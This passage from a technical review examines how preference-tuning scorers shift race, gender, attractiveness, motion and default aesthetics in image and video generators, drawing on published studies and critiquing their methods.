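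The researchers wanted to know whether this changes a person's apparent race when the prompt names only an occupation and a setting, such as a doctor working in a hospital. Generators rarely produce varied people for such prompts, so the researchers searched for noise that would. For each of 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation, they used FLUX.1-dev to make three reference images from a prompt that named the full combination. They then adjusted a second generator's noise to make its image resemble the references, as measured by CLIP, first with the gender in the prompt and then without it. Some searches failed, so the groups started with unequal numbers of images.

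When ReNO optimized images for a higher HPS score, 89.2% of the images that initially showed non-White people changed to show White-presenting people. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. People who were White in the initial images nearly always stayed White. Optimizing for ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women into men, and optimizing for CLIP changed more than 26%.

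These rates don't predict the effects of tuning, because ReNO follows the scorer's gradient separately for each image, whereas tuning changes weights that all images share.

### Is the scorer responsible?

The special noise is a weak point in the design. If a generator nearly always draws a White doctor, noise that produces a Black doctor may be so unusual that almost any disturbance makes the generator draw a White doctor again. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran two relevant checks.

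In the first check, they reversed the optimization, so that ReNO lowered the score. Non-White people mostly stayed non-White, and with HPS and ImageReward more of the other images became Black-presenting. A general tendency to slip back to the default should have appeared in this run too, because it starts from the same noise, so the direction of the score matters. However, lowering a score may also darken or damage an image, which could mislead the classifier.

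The second check replaced the scorer with a formula that measures only the amount of fine detail in an image. The formula uses no training data, so it roughly shows how much people's appearance changes when ReNO optimizes for something unrelated to people. The 89.2% and the other rates include this background drift.

Another concern is that Abdel Magid and colleagues also used CLIP to classify the generated images. They averaged its representations of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender, and assigned each generated image to the closest average. HPS is a fine-tuned CLIP, so raising an image's HPS score might shift the features that the classifier uses without visibly changing the image much. But ImageReward uses a different network, BLIP, and still had a rate of 76.1%, while CLIP had the lowest rate of the three. Shared features are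 therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect.

A separate test used prompts that named the person's gender and an everyday activity or object, such as eating a pizza. PickScore raised the share of sexualized images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. A classifier graded each image on a four-level scale, and every grade above neutral counted as sexualized. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. This is a change in how the generator depicts women, and it could happen with or without a loss of variety.

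### Scoring matched images

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of generated images that differ mainly in the apparent race or gender of the person. For each prompt, they fitted

score ≈ β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender)

and they ranked the racial groups by score within each set. HPS and ImageReward put White people first and Asian people last. This order persisted when the prompt described a bad trait, such as dishonesty, so it doesn't depend on an association between White people and flattering words. VQAScore, which asks a vision-language model whether an image shows what the text describes, did depend on the wording. It ranked White people highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones. CLIP generally ranked Black people last.

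Ranks don't show how large the gaps are, and the size of the gaps varied. Still, GRPO can magnify even a small gap.

Scorers tended to prefer male faces for occupations with mostly male workers in US employment statistics, and female faces for those with mostly female workers. The only exceptions were a substantial number of mostly female occupations for which scorers preferred male faces. The gender gaps were smaller in images with uniforms and workplaces than in plain portraits, presumably because the setting gave the scorer other evidence of the occupation.

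The matched images also differ in small ways, such as earrings or background details. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) gives a reason to worry about relying on generated images. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in each image and left the other pixels almost unchanged. On faces generated by SDXL, the LAION predictor gave clearly higher scores to darker skin. On 210 real photographs, it gave the unedited image close to the highest score and scored lighter skin only slightly higher than darker skin, a gap 6.5 times smaller than the opposite gap on generated faces.

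This shows that a bias measured on generated faces can shrink or reverse on photographs. Generated faces are arguably the more relevant test for tuning, since those are what the scorer will rate. The result doesn't refute the racial rankings, because skin lightness is only one part of how people perceive race, as Xu acknowledges.

The bias could come from the people who made the choices as well as from the underlying networks. Abdel Magid and colleagues report that *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a paper mainly about video, found gender and racial preferences in the data behind HPS and PickScore.

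### Beauty, age and weight

Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 portraits and scored the results against the prompt "a photo of a face". Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). ImageReward's correlation with attractiveness was only 0.30. Making a face chubbier tended to lower its score, with correlations of −0.58 for HPSv2.1, −0.46 for MPS and −0.45 for HPSv3. PickScore also favored younger faces (0.56).

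An edit can change more than the intended attribute, so Mannering and colleagues also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs. The correlation between its scores and attractiveness fell to 0.35.

They then used ReNO to raise the HPSv2.1 score of images for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With the generator PixArt-α, the average attractiveness rating, given by a separate network on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The images therefore matched the prompt less, even though their score for matching it went up.

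In their most useful experiments on tuning, Mannering and colleagues changed the weights of two models. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with AlignProp to raise HPSv2.1 scores, and a small model that generates only faces with DRaFT to raise PickScore. Predicted attractiveness rose in both. For the face model, they compared 1,000 images made from the same seeds before and after tuning. Faces tended to become younger and more feminine, and non-White faces often became White.

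This avoids the main weakness of the ReNO study, because the noise was ordinary and the untuned model already produced people of several races. But the face model takes no prompt and was trained on celebrity photographs, so a general image generator might change less, or differently. Tuning also removed some visible defects, which may explain part of the rise in attractiveness. The spread of attractiveness also narrowed, partly because many faces had reached the top of the scale.

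The studies found opposite effects on gender. ImageReward turned many women into men in Abdel Magid and colleagues' images. HPSv2.1 did the reverse in Mannering and colleagues' ReNO test, changing 61 faces from male to female and only 3 from female to male. The first test used prompts for people at work and the second used prompts for a face, which may explain the difference. A scorer could rate images of men higher for some occupations and still rate feminine features higher in a close-up.

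Evidence on skin texture is indirect. Xu found that PickScore gave strongly blurred photographs of faces higher scores than the originals, so tuning on it would favor smooth skin. The LAION predictor and ImageReward penalized blur, however, so this bias isn't common to all scorers.

Body size is harder to test. Xu widened and narrowed the torsos of generated people, and most scorers gave their highest scores to the unedited versions. Scores fell as distortion increased (correlation −0.396) and were almost unrelated to body width (0.004). Xu concludes that this method can't measure a preference about bodies. The best evidence here that scorers favor thinness is therefore the "chubby" result, which concerns only faces.

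### Faces that prompts ask for

The face prompts in DivGenBench, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, specify who should appear. On these prompts, tuning FLUX.1-dev using Flow-GRPO with HPSv2.1 as the only reward raised the average similarity between faces from 0.280 to 0.391. For comparison, two faces count as the same person at a similarity of 0.5 in a study of group scenes that uses the same face-recognition method.

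These figures don't show which faces the generator settled on, or whom it draws when the prompt leaves the choice open.

Adding a CLIP score to the reward prevented this loss. That seems to conflict with the ReNO result, in which CLIP itself turned 36.2% of non-White people White, but the prompts can explain both results. If the prompt asks for an elderly South Asian woman, an image of anyone else gets a lower CLIP score. If it asks only for a doctor, the kind of doctor that CLIP associates with the word can score higher. A reward for following the prompt may therefore protect only the groups that users name.

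### Repeated faces in group scenes

Generators also repeat faces within a single picture. In *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*, Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025) prompted FLUX.1-dev for scenes with two to seven people, and only 48.2% of its images had no repeated faces. Their remedy, DisCo, tunes the generator with Flow-GRPO and a four-part reward.

The first part is one minus the highest similarity between any two faces in the image, so the reward is 0.2 if the two most alike have a similarity of 0.8. The second part uses the average similarity of all the faces in the 21 images made for a prompt, and rewards an image if including its faces lowers that average. If the average is 0.40 with the image and 0.36 without it, the reward is 1/(1 + e^(5 × 0.04)), or 0.45, below the neutral 0.5. The third part is 1 if the image has the right number of people and 0 otherwise,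 and the fourth is the HPSv3 score.

Borse and colleagues added the parts to FLUX.1 Krea one at a time. The last column of the table gives the number of different faces across the whole test as a share of the number of people requested.

| Training | Right number of people | No repeated face in the image | Different faces across all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1 Krea) | 73.6% | 45.8% | 50.6% |
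| Variety within each image | 66.2% | 78.6% | 50.8% |
| Variety across images added | 67.3% | 80.2% | 72.5% |
| Number of people added | 81.1% | 83.2% | 68.3% |
| HPSv3 added | 79.2% | 82.6% | 73.7% |
| Smaller groups first | 83.5% | 89.7% | 90.6% |

With only the first part, the generator stopped repeating faces within an image but reused them in other images. It also drew the wrong number of people more often, because leaving someone out is an easy way to avoid a repeat. HPSv3 helped prevent another shortcut, arranging faces in an unnatural grid.

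The full DisCo method raised the share of FLUX.1-dev's images without a repeated face from 48.2% to 98.6%. The test used the same face-recognition network as the reward, so it probably overstates DisCo's improvement. Borse and colleagues asked 25 people to choose the more varied image in each of 22 pairs, and their collective choices matched the automatic measure for every pair. The average share of people in an image with the same body type fell from 0.55 to 0.49, although the reward didn't measure body type.

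DisCo shows that reinforcement learning can increase the variety of faces even when the reward includes a preference score, as long as the reward also includes variety. Borse and colleagues found repeated faces in generators as released, so their results don't show that preference tuning caused the repetition. Distinct faces also don't guarantee demographic variety, because seven young White women with different faces would earn a perfect score for distinctness.

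A comparison of released generators provides weak evidence that preference tuning increases repetition. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which Mannering and colleagues list as having had no preference tuning, avoided repeats in 69.1% of its images, the highest rate among the untreated open generators. The rate for Qwen-Image, which was preference-tuned, was 49.0%. But Stable Diffusion also got the number of people wrong most often, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 reached 85.1%, so preference tuning may have little to do with the differences in repetition.

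### Which distribution to compare with

The effect of tuning on demographic variety depends on how varied the base model was. Suppose ordinary noise behaved like the noise in the ReNO study, so that 89.2% of non-White people became White and nobody changed the other way. The share of White people would then rise from 90% to 98.9% in one base model, and from 50% to 94.6% in a more varied one. In Mannering and colleagues' ReNO test with PixArt-α, the measured change in race was zero because the classifier already labeled all 300 faces White before optimization.

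The right way to find out what tuning changed is to compare the tuned model's output with the base model's for the same prompts and seeds. Judging whether either output is acceptable also requires a target, such as equal shares of each group or the actual makeup of an occupation, and the choice of target can reverse the judgment. If a base model draws men 70% of the time, a shift toward women first brings its output closer to equal shares and overshoots them only if women come to exceed 50%.

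US employment statistics are a poor guide to who works as a nurse or pilot in other countries, so they are a less neutral target for generated images than they seem. Tuning on a scorer that reflects these statistics also wouldn't reproduce them. If 80% of the people in an occupation are women and the scorer slightly prefers images of women, strong tuning will push the share of women in generated images toward 100%.

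A scorer may have influenced even the base model. Mannering and colleagues could not tell from the documentation whether a compressed version of FLUX.1-dev had gone through preference tuning, so the 0.280 in DivGenBench may already include some effect of it. Developers also use scorers to choose training data, and Xu notes that they filtered images for Stable Diffusion with the LAION predictor. Taylor and colleagues found that a cutoff of 6.5 on that predictor disproportionately kept images whose captions mention women and disproportionately removed those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people. A comparison of a model before and after tuning would miss any skew from that filtering, because the base model already has it.

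## People, motion and camera work in tuned video generators

Developers tune video generators with the same methods they use for image generators, and often with the same scorers. PickScore and the HPS family take only single images, so developers usually score a clip's frames one at a time and average the results. *KVPO* (2026), for example, uses the average HPSv3 score as its reward for visual quality, and adds separate scores for motion and for how well the clip matches its prompt.

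### Why scorers can favor still clips

An average of frame scores doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so it can't reward good movement. It can penalize movement indirectly, because fast-moving subjects often come out blurred or distorted. Suppose five frames of a running dog score 9, 10, 12, 10 and 9, for an average of 10. Holding the third frame for the whole clip would raise the average to 12. Clips made for the same prompt could also become more alike, for the same reason that images do.

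According to the *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), tuning this open video generator on the HPSv3 scorer alone pushed it toward static clips. To counter this, its developers added a second scorer for motion and trained it on grayscale video so that color couldn't affect its ratings.

Scorers that process whole clips can have the same bias. VideoAlign, which some papers call VideoReward, gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. Li, Gao and colleagues took clips from video-editing models and repeated frames to slow or freeze the motion (*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, 2026). VideoAlign gave its highest motion score to an altered version in 98% of cases, perhaps because a frozen clip has no flicker or distorted movement. Human raters chose the original over even the least slowed version in 96% of votes.

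Longer tuning can make these weaknesses worse. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), tuning on PickScore soon made videos worse than the base model's, while tuning on VideoAlign improved them at first and then gradually undid the gain.

### Who appears in tuned videos

The most detailed study of people in tuned videos is *From Preferences to Prejudice*, by Cai, Qiu and colleagues. Their test, VideoBiasEval, uses prompts for 42 actions, such as baking, fishing and sweeping, with ten videos per prompt. One set of prompts mentions only "a person", and another also names one of seven ethnic groups. Three vision-language models labeled the person's apparent gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each clip, and the majority label counted. On 400 videos, these labels correlated with human judgments at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

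Cai and colleagues compared two tuned models with their base models. InstructVideo is ModelScope tuned with HPSv2.0, and T2V-Turbo is VideoCrafter-2 tuned with HPSv2.1 and two models that compare videos with text. The diversity index in the table is the chance that two randomly chosen videos show people from different ethnic groups. It would be 0.857 for seven equally common groups. The share of men comes from prompts that name an ethnic group, and the other columns come from prompts that don't.

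| Model | Videos of White people, out of 420 | Ethnic diversity index | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope (base) | 407 (96.9%) | 0.054 | 74.1% |
| InstructVideo (tuned) | 413 (98.3%) | 0.027 | 76.5% |
| VideoCrafter-2 (base) | 374 (89.0%) | 0.125 | 87.9% |
| T2V-Turbo (tuned) | 373 (88.8%) | 0.112 | 91.5% |

The skew before tuning was far larger than anything tuning added. InstructVideo's diversity index halved, but that reflects only six more videos of White people out of 420. Neither drop in the index was statistically significant, and the rise in the share of men was significant only for T2V-Turbo. The base models' male skew probably didn't come from their video training data, because clips of these actions in that data showed slightly more women than men.

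The counts in the table correct an error in the paper's explanation of its representation scores. The paper defines a group's score as its share of videos minus one seventh, so no score should be below −0.143. Yet the score for Black people in ModelScope's videos is −0.195. The published scores add up to zero over the groups that appeared, which means the calculation subtracted one divided by the number of those groups. ModelScope's videos showed five groups, so it subtracted 0.2. With this correction, the shares convert to whole numbers of videos, apart from rounding and one small discrepancy.

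The error matters most when a group disappears. VideoCrafter-2 made four videos of Black people and T2V-Turbo made none, which raised the baseline from one fifth to one quarter. The score for White people therefore fell by 0.052, which the paper describes as a reduction in White dominance, although the number of videos of White people fell by only one. Videos of East Asian people fell from 21 to 3, and videos of Middle Eastern people rose from 19 to 43.

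### From raters' choices to videos

Cai and colleagues also traced gender preferences from raters to scorers to videos. In HPDv2, raters chose the image of a man over the image of a woman more often for 18 of the 26 actions with usable pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, they chose the woman more often for 11 of 18 actions. HPSv2.0, which was trained on HPDv2, scored images of men 0.60 standard deviations higher on average. PickScore and HPSv2.1 scored images of women higher, by 0.12 and 0.10, but CLIP, the network all three scorers are built on, already scored them 0.07 higher.

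The researchers then tuned a faster, distilled version of VideoCrafter-2 with each scorer. The share of men started at 90%, rose to 96% with HPSv2.0, and fell to 61% with HPSv2.1 and 69% with PickScore. Each shift matches the direction of the scorer's preference. But the share of men rose in T2V-Turbo, which also used HPSv2.1 as one of its scorers, so the rest of the training setup must matter too.

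The evidence for a similar chain for ethnicity is weak. White people made up 43% of the HPDv2 preferences that Cai and colleagues counted, but this could reflect the images raters were given to choose from. HPSv2.0 gave images of White people the lowest average score of the seven groups, whereas Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS generally ranked them highest.

The corrected shares also reverse the paper's conclusion that HPSv2.1 improved the balance for White and Black people in this trial. Videos of White people rose from 374 to 390, and those of Black people fell from five to zero. After tuning with either version of HPS, every video showed a White or Middle Eastern person.

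Tuning also made people's apparent ethnicity and gender more consistent within a clip. The share of clips with the same ethnicity label in every sampled frame rose from 57% to 83% with HPSv2.1, and the share with the same gender label rose from 89% to 98% with HPSv2.0. This consistency is an improvement, though Cai and colleagues point out that it can also make a stereotyped depiction look more natural. Part of the gain could come from reduced motion, because nearly identical frames tend to get identical labels.

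In a final trial, Cai and colleagues deliberately skewed the preference data by gender. They built 2.94 million pairs of generated images with the same action and ethnic group, where one image showed a man and the other a woman. The man's image always won in one version of the dataset, and the woman's always won in the other. The share of men was 98% after tuning with the scorer trained to prefer men, and 65% with the one trained to prefer women. They didn't train a neutral scorer because they expected it to leave the existing skew in place.

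Developers can shift the gender balance through the scorer's training data, but the size of the shift is hard to predict. The scorer built to favor women did so by 0.74 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for HPSv2.1, yet HPSv2.1 reduced the share of men slightly more.

### How much tuned videos move

VBench, a widely used video benchmark, measures "dynamic degree", the percentage of clips with substantial motion. It calculates this from optical flow, which estimates how far each part of the picture moves between frames.

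Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, tested several rewards on Wan2.1, an open video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, compared ordinary DPO with their own variant on a generator from Snap Research, using two sets of prompts that ask for difficult or energetic motion.

| Generator and prompts | Tuning | Dynamic degree before | Dynamic degree after |
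|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1, VBench | VideoAlign | 54.2 | 2.8 |
| Wan2.1, VBench | VideoAlign and HPSv3 | 54.2 | 5.6 |
| Wan2.1, VBench | VideoAlign, HPSv3 and a motion reward | 54.2 | 75.0 |
| Snap generator, VideoJAM-bench | Ordinary DPO | 84.2 | 80.3 |
| Snap generator, MotionBench | Ordinary DPO | 83.7 | 72.6 |
| Snap generator, VideoJAM-bench | DenseDPO | 84.2 | 85.4 |
| Snap generator, MotionBench | DenseDPO | 83.7 | 84.7 |

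The first two rows show an extreme loss of motion, even though the reward included VideoAlign's motion score. When HPSv3 replaced VideoAlign's visual score, Wan2.1's overall VBench score rose from 76.0 to 80.4, even though only about one clip in 18 still moved substantially.

*VideoDPO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports higher VBench totals for all three generators tuned, but there is reason for caution about this result. The team made four clips per prompt and trained on the best and worst according to a combined score. That score includes the amount of motion, but it also includes consistency, smoothness and lack of flicker, and a frozen clip satisfies those three perfectly.

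Other results show smaller losses or even gains. *VisionReward* (2024) reports that DPO cut CogVideoX-5B's motion score from 0.053 to 0.034, whereas MaPO, another preference method, left it at 0.052 but hardly changed the overall preference score. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, Flow-GRPO left Wan2.1's dynamic degree almost unchanged but didn't raise its HPSv3 score. In both cases, motion may have held up only because tuning had little effect of any kind.

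The effect of tuning on motion also depends on the generator. Li, Gao and colleagues tuned two video-editing systems on the same reward, which combined appearance and consistency between frames. Motion fell by 61% in UniVideo but rose by 19% in a system based on CogVideoX-2B, although the second result comes from only eight source clips.

Different guidance settings can distort comparisons of motion as well as variety. In untuned models, guidance raised the dynamic degree of Wan2.1 from 54 to 65 but lowered that of SkyReels, which animates still images, from 65 to 48.

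### Why people's choices can slow videos down

Wu, Kag and colleagues attribute the loss of motion under DPO to the pairs of clips that raters compare. Their generator made slow clips well, but its energetic clips often had distorted limbs or flicker. Raters therefore tended to choose the cleaner, slower clip, and training on those choices with DPO made the generator's clips slower.

This can be reconciled with the finding that people overwhelmingly rejected slowed clips. Both versions in that test came from the same clip, so slowing the motion didn't remove errors such as a distorted hand. Together, the results suggest that people dislike visible errors more than they like stillness. A generator that made energetic clips without errors might lose less motion from the same kind of human feedback.

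DenseDPO removes the association between motion and errors from the training pairs. It adds noise to a real video twice and has the generator denoise both copies, which gives two clips with similar movement but different details. Raters compare the clips one second at a time. In over 60% of pairs, each clip won at least one segment, which a single rating of the whole pair would not have shown. DenseDPO matched ordinary DPO on visual quality and prompt-following with about a third as many labeled pairs, and people judged its clips to have more motion.

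### Rewards for motion and the camera

Choi and colleagues' remedy was to reward optical flow directly, which raised dynamic degree well above the base model's. Dynamic degree also relies on optical flow, so the gain partly shows that the generator learned what it was rewarded for. The results also depended on the tuning method. On SkyReels, their method raised dynamic degree from 65 to 72, but two other methods using the same reward mixture ended at 48 and 51. *SHIFT* (2026) adds the tracks of individual points to optical flow, so its reward also covers motion over longer periods.

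More optical flow doesn't necessarily mean better movement. In *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) warn that strong motion rewards can produce flicker and camera shake. Their method, TaRoS, adjusts the reward weights during training, reducing the weight of any reward that no longer distinguishes the clips in a group. It gave Wan2.1 a slightly higher overall VBench score than DanceGRPO did, but dynamic degree was about 58 with both, according to Choi and colleagues' table.

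Li, Gao and colleagues instead built a scorer that receives the differences between successive frames as an extra input. They trained it to prefer original clips to slowed ones. They also trained it to prefer originals to clips with random jitter, so that it wouldn't simply reward more movement. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 87% of the altered clips, compared with 32% for the reward that had cut UniVideo's motion by 61% when used for tuning. Tuning UniVideo on the new scorer left its motion almost unchanged.

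None of these experiments measures camera work separately. Optical flow picks up both camera movement, such as a slow pan across an empty room, and subject movement, such as a dancer in front of a fixed camera. A tuned generator could therefore keep the same dynamic degree while replacing varied subject movement with the same gentle push forward in every clip. To detect that, researchers would need to measure camera and subject movement separately and compare each across many clips.

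### Variety between clips

Motion within a clip is also different from variety between clips. Ten nearly still clips of different scenes would score low on dynamic degree, while ten energetic clips of the same dancer doing the same steps in the same studio would score high. VBench's scene score doesn't measure variety between clips either, because it only checks whether the requested setting appears.

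The best evidence on variety between clips from tuned video generators is Cai and colleagues' data on gender and ethnicity, which doesn't cover scenes, layouts or kinds of movement. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) makes a broader comparison, using the middle frames of clips made from eight seeds for the same prompt, and finds clear differences between methods in the variety of pose, layout and composition. But it studies generators distilled to run in fewer steps, and it judges the differences by eye. Repeating the comparison before and after preference tuning, with DreamSim distances for the frames and a separate measure for movement, would show whether tuned video generators lose variety the way image generators do.

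## The recognizable look of commercial image generators

Many commercial image generators have a default look, or house aesthetic, that appears when the prompt doesn't specify a style. Preference tuning probably contributes to it, but so do other parts of the product, and companies seldom release the versions that would let outsiders separate the causes.

*Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of a report by the startup Krea, lists common features of the "AI look": overly smooth skin, blurred backgrounds, bland compositions, and oversaturated or uniformly bright images. The list fits some products better than others. Krea had earlier complained of excessive contrast in an announcement quoted in Why Try AI's *Hands-on with Krea 1*, and in 2025 many users of ChatGPT's image generator complained of a yellow tint.

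The look can persist even when the prompt asks for a style. In Aperture's *How Can Image-Makers Open Up AI’s Mysterious “Black Box”?*, the art historian Noam Elcott and his colleague Tim Trombley asked SDXL for a Dorothea Lange photograph of a mother and child on a truck. SDXL gave the woman airbrushed skin, shiny white teeth and clean clothes, although Lange photographed rural poverty in the United States during the Great Depression. DALL·E 3, Grok and Flux drew more accurate anatomy, but Elcott and Trombley thought the results looked no more like Lange's work.

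They blame the default look on aesthetic scoring. When they trained LoRA weights for SDXL on about 1,000 of Lange's photographs, its images came much closer to her style. But this doesn't test their explanation, because training on her photographs would pull a generator toward her style whatever had caused its default look. Jena and colleagues also used SDXL as their base model, which suggests that some of the polish was there before the kind of tuning they studied.

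### What the makers say

Midjourney has long presented its look as a feature. According to *Midjourney 5.1* (2023), the company called that version "more opinionated" than version 5 and much easier to use with short prompts. The claims are related because a short prompt leaves the generator to choose the lighting, colors and mood.

Midjourney's default look changed several times in 2026. When version 8 came out in March, the company said its standard aesthetic wasn't finished and pointed users who wanted photorealism to a "raw" mode, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney v8 rolls out with 5x faster generation but charges 4x more*. Midjourney said the aesthetics of version 8.1 were consistent with version 7. The user guide *Midjourney V8 Prompting* (2026) describes 8.1 as less "hyper-polished" than 8.0. Version 8.2 followed on July 24, according to VidMuse's *Midjourney 8.2*. In *Version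 8.2*, Midjourney promised bolder and edgier images. Another guide, *Midjourney V8 vs V7*, also describes 8.2's house style as bolder than 8.1's, and adds that raw mode removes almost all of the house style.

These changes took about four months, and one setting turns off most of the look. Both facts suggest that the look doesn't come entirely from the original training data. Human ratings evidently helped shape version 8.2, because Midjourney thanked users for rating images. It didn't say whether it used the ratings to tune the generator, to improve personalization (which adapts images to a user's taste), or both.

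Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, from the maker of the FLUX generators, calls oversaturated textures "a known issue in text-to-image generation" and presents the new model as a way to avoid them.

There is less evidence about the current generators from Google and OpenAI. In a talk described by AI Engineer (2026), Krea's Sangwu Lee contrasted his company's goal of stylistic diversity with the reliable outputs of Google's Nano Banana Pro and a recent OpenAI model. This is weak evidence because Lee works for a competitor. Images from the earlier Nano Banana scored well on HPSv3 in Guo and colleagues' test, but HPSv3 doesn't measure how much the images resemble one another.

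### Krea's diagnosis

Krea and Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Krea on July 31, 2025, as The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea* reports. Krea attributes the AI look partly to developers' focus on abilities that are easy to measure, such as counting objects and rendering text, which it says made their images blander. It also blames the LAION predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, scoring models that developers use in both training and evaluation. Krea says these models rank images from today's stronger generators poorly and favor features such as female portraits, soft focus and brightness.

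Krea divides training into two stages. The first should cover as many styles and subjects as possible, including bad images so that users can later tell the generator what to avoid. The second should deliberately narrow the output toward a chosen look. Krea describes this as mode collapse, and found that fewer than a million carefully selected images were enough for it.

Krea argues that combining different people's tastes produces compromises with simple symmetrical layouts, soft textures and little variety of color. Suppose half of the raters give grainy street photographs 9 out of 10 and line drawings 3, while the other half do the reverse, and everyone gives glossy, centered portraits 7. The photographs and drawings both average 6, so a scorer trained on the average ranks the portraits first, although they are nobody's favorite. A generator strongly tuned on that scorer would then favor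 the portraits.

Krea's solution was to tune toward one clear taste. This can remove the default glossy finish without widening the range of images. Black Forest Labs calls FLUX.1 Krea both "opinionated" and diverse, but independent tests give mixed support. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, requests for a rougher look had more effect on FLUX.1 Krea than on FLUX.1-dev. In Borse and colleagues' tests of group scenes, however, FLUX.1 Krea repeated faces slightly more often than FLUX.1-dev.

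### Telling products apart

In *Platform Vernaculars* (Varghese, 2025), visual professionals identified Flux images 82% of the time, Midjourney images 78% and Stable Diffusion images 71%, which they couldn't have done if every product had the same look. The study also analyzed 306 images, 102 each from Midjourney 6.0, SDXL and Flux Pro. The prompts didn't specify a place, culture or ethnicity; one asked for children chasing butterflies in a field.

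Dramatic lighting appeared in 91% of Midjourney's images, which averaged 4.5 out of 5 for color saturation. Flux's images looked more like commercial photography, and Stable Diffusion's varied most in style. People in the images looked Western by default 73% of the time. So products can share a default toward Western-looking people and still differ in lighting and finish.

The recognition figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't describe the test. If participants chose among the three products, guessing would have been right about 33% of the time, and all three figures are far above that. But the paper doesn't report the number of images or whether the products made them from the same prompts. If the prompts differed, participants could have identified the products from the subject matter. A computer classifier might not provide better evidence of a visible look, since it could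 identify a product from pixel patterns that people can't see.

Varghese also reports that the choice of platform accounted for 54% of the variance in visual outcomes (η² = 0.542). This statistic divides the variation between products by the total variation:

η² = between-product variation / (between-product variation + within-product variation)

Varghese takes the result as a challenge to the idea that AI makes images more homogeneous. It is evidence against the claim that these three products look the same, but each product could still be repeating itself. Suppose the variation between products and the variation within them both equal 1, so that η² is 0.50. If each product's images then become more uniform and the within-product variation falls to 0.5, η² rises to 0.67. A high η² can therefore come from large differences between products or from little variety within each one.

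In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues write that many systems have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics as developers pursued reliability. To test this, researchers would need to give several products the same prompts at two or more dates and check whether the average distance between images from different products fell. Varghese compared the products only once, using versions that their makers have since replaced, so the study can't show whether products are becoming more alike.

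### A loop that ends in lighthouses

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) studied what happens when a generator's images become the source of its next prompts. SDXL made an image from a prompt, and LLaVA, a vision-language model, described the image in at most 50 words. That description became SDXL's next prompt. They repeated this 100 times in each run.

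The researchers chose 100 starting prompts to be as different from one another as possible. They ran each prompt at seven settings of LLaVA's temperature, which controls the randomness of its wording, for a total of 700 runs. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Descriptions changed quickly at first, but the change per round leveled off after about 20 rounds. The final images, which Hintze and colleagues call "visual elevator music", repeated the same few subjects, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night.

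The researchers counted 12 motifs, but that number is approximate. An algorithm grouped the final descriptions, not the images, and a rule of thumb set the number of groups. The same procedure found 15 to 20 groups at individual temperatures but only 12 when the researchers pooled all the runs. The pooled set contains every description, so it can't really have fewer motifs than one of its parts.

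The pictures clearly repeat subjects, even without an exact count, but it is harder to tell why. Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 combinations of four generators and four captioning models. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variance in how much the descriptions changed from one round to the next, and the choice of generator explained 0.2%. These figures measure the amount of change, not which motifs the runs ended on, but they are no reason to blame the generators in particular. The instruction to describe each image "in vivid, artistic terms" may also have favored dramatic scenery.

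Hintze and colleagues compare the loop to experiments where people pass stories along from memory and the stories drift toward what the tellers already expect. The loop could also resemble automated workflows in which one model makes pictures, another describes or judges them, and nobody checks the results. It doesn't resemble ordinary use, where a person writes the prompt and looks at the first images. The loop shows that a system can settle on a few conventional subjects without any tuning during the process, but it doesn't model preference tuning, because the networks' weights never change and nothing scores the images.

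### Filtered data and handpicked images

A generator's look can start to narrow before any tuning, when developers choose its training images. Taylor and colleagues tested the LAION aesthetic predictor on art collections and found that filtering with it can remove whole styles. They measured the effect only on those collections. Measuring it on a generator would require training two copies, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

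Lee, Millon and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when they built Krea 2. They point out that a filter may reject a blurry picture even when the photographer wanted the blur, so they used quality scores only to remove extremely poor images, not to give high-scoring ones more weight. They also excluded AI-generated images, because they found that even a small proportion biased the generator's output. If other developers don't exclude them, one product's look could spread to another through training data, even if the two products don't share a scorer.

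After the first round of training, many developers continue with supervised tuning on a small set of attractive images. Meta reported in 2023 that after it tuned its Emu generator on a few thousand handpicked images, people preferred the tuned version's pictures for visual appeal 82.9% of the time over those from the untuned version. The comparison didn't measure how much variety the tuning removed.

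Supervised tuning can also make images less glossy. Lee and colleagues found it especially helpful for reducing the high saturation and texture problems common in earlier versions of Krea 2. Those versions had not yet had preference tuning, so preference tuning can't have been the original cause of the oversaturated color, at least in this generator.

### Guidance and distillation

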